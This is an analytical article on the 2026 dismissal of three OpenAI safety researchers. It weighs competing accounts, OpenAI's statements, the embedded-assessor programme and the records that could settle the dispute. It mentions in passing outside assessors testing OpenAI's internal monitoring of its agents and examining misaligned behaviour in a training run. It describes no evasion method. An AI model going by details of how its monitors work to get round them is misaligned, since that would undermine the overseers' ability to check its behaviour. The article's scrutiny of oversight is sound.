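| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it |

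The three are first-hand witnesses to what managers told them. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts support each other to some extent, since both say that OpenAI objected to contact with outsiders, but they published their posts together and may have discussed what to write. Wang's account is credible because someone inventing a story about persecution would be unlikely to include the company's accusation that she had looked at an executive's email.

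### OpenAI's successive statements

OpenAI's explanation has become broader but no more specific. The day after the first statement, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) repeated reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. On 9 October, OpenAI posted that the three had "violated clear policies" and that it needed a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, in a statement to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. None of these statements identifies a document, a recipient or a date.

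Two of OpenAI's replies are hard to reconcile. Forlini notes that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR. But Huo paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the work the three did with an outside evaluation group. This implies that some of the mishandling happened in that work, which partly supports Korbak's account of what he was told.

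The many news articles about the dismissals rely on few sources. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) and CBS News quote the same OpenAI post as ABC News. Forlini and Huo obtained additional replies from OpenAI, and the *Journal* may have had its own sources. The rest of the coverage is based on OpenAI's statements and what the three researchers published on 8 October.

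Nobody outside that dispute has confirmed either version. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when Huo asked. It has since published work on OpenAI, including a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring, but nothing on why Korbak lost his job. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's board does not appear to have commented either.

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three in the same week and gave their handling of information as the reason. Both also say they want the same policies. In their four-page letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor, bring in outside auditors and preserve open debate about safety. The research leader replied in the internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed. The memo is dated the day before the letter became public, so OpenAI's leaders had evidently read the letter by then.

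The rest is three separate disputes: whether the researchers broke rules, whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them, and whether the dismissals have silenced other employees. News coverage tends to treat these as one dispute about whether OpenAI punished whistleblowers.

### Whether the researchers broke rules

Balesni's denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation. He says he never shared intellectual property, while the company accuses the three of mishandling "sensitive information", which could include a schedule, a test result or a colleague's opinion. The three confirmed in the letter that he did share materials, but wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details first. He followed OpenAI's policy if it let him decide what was sensitive, but if it required someone else's approval, he could have broken it by sharing even a harmless document. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI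 in 2024 was about the same kind of judgement.

Wang's case depends on the difference between having access to an inbox and using it. A permission that IT forgot to remove explains why she could open the executive's email, but doesn't show whether she did so after the recruiting work had ended. If she did, looking once by accident would be very different from reading the executive's messages for weeks.

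Korbak had permission to talk to METR, so the question is whether he told it more than the terms of the investigation allowed. A technical contact has to make many small decisions about what an investigator needs to know, and a cautious lawyer or a conscientious researcher could object to some of them.

The three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this, but they were responding to accounts they said were circulating among staff. The subject was sensitive, and on 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents.

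At least one of the three probably broke some written rule, because confidentiality policies are broad and safety researchers who work with outsiders have many chances to break them. OpenAI's claim of a "pattern of misconduct" is much stronger than that. OpenAI also describes the three as a group, so its statements could be accurate about one of them and unfair to another.

### Whether that was the reason

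An employer can find a genuine violation and still use it as a pretext. Balesni calls the firings "pretextual" and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He knows what managers told him, but he is inferring their real motive.

The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rules. Suppose 40 people, including the three safety researchers, had shared internal material without approval over two years. If the company dismissed 36 of them, the three received the normal penalty. If it dismissed only the three and warned the other 37, the researchers' safety work would look like part of the reason, unless their violations were much more serious.

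It would also help to know how the investigation began. OpenAI may have searched for the source of The Information's article, failed to find it, and discovered other violations in the process, though there is no direct evidence of this. That would explain why three people lost their jobs in the same week for three different reasons. OpenAI's claim that it found violations and the employees' claims that they leaked nothing could then all be true. But if the search covered only the safety team, it would have missed any violations elsewhere.

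Wang wrote that the three were "not the first" to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 are a precedent, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much more limited access. OpenAI did not end that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR among the company's first assessors. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. A company that had fired people simply for talking to METR would be less likely to invite it back, so this is some evidence for OpenAI's version, though not strong evidence,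 because public criticism after the firings gave OpenAI a reason to be seen working with METR.

Their fear of limited access proved better founded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that some researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. But OpenAI might have imposed the same limits even if it had never dismissed anyone.

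### Whether the dismissals silenced others

Dismissals can frighten people whatever the employer intended, so the research leader's assurance that OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns doesn't address whether its dismissals frighten employees. And if the company won't say which rule the person broke, employees can't tell how to avoid being fired too.

The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak. They no longer worked there, so they presumably heard this from former colleagues, and frightened colleagues are the most likely to contact them. Their claim is plausible and shows that some people are worried, but it doesn't show how many.

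OpenAI's new assessors may not be able to find out. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, but an employee who fears the company would still have to let it know about the conversation.

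OpenAI could therefore be right that it dismissed the three for breaking its rules, and they could be right that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid. It is also possible that the three broke rules, that OpenAI would have overlooked this in a less troublesome employee, and that hardly anyone else has changed their behavior.

### Records that would settle the disputes

| Dispute | Record | Holder | Expected if OpenAI is right | Expected if the three are right |
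|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's use of the inbox | Email access logs and her request to IT | OpenAI | Messages opened after the recruiting work ended | A request to remove access, and no later use |
| Balesni's sharing | The materials, and the policy in force | OpenAI, and the recipients for the materials | Content that needed approval he did not have | Only content he was free to share |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Their messages, and the terms of the investigation | OpenAI and METR | Disclosures outside the terms | Disclosures within them |
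| The reason for the dismissals | The start of the investigation, and penalties in similar cases | OpenAI | Similar penalties for other staff | Milder penalties for other staff |
| The effect on colleagues | Safety concerns raised before and after, and a confidential staff survey | OpenAI | Little change | Fewer concerns and more fear |

OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. METR could check Korbak's account against its own messages, but it probably owes OpenAI confidentiality and now depends on OpenAI for model access. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce much of the rest. The board's Safety and Security Committee could also ask for the files and report its findings without publishing them.

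Privacy is a good reason for a company not to publish personnel records, but a weaker reason not to tell former employees what they are accused of. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. On 8 October, Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. If OpenAI sent such a letter, the three would have to answer particular accusations, and they could publish the letter.
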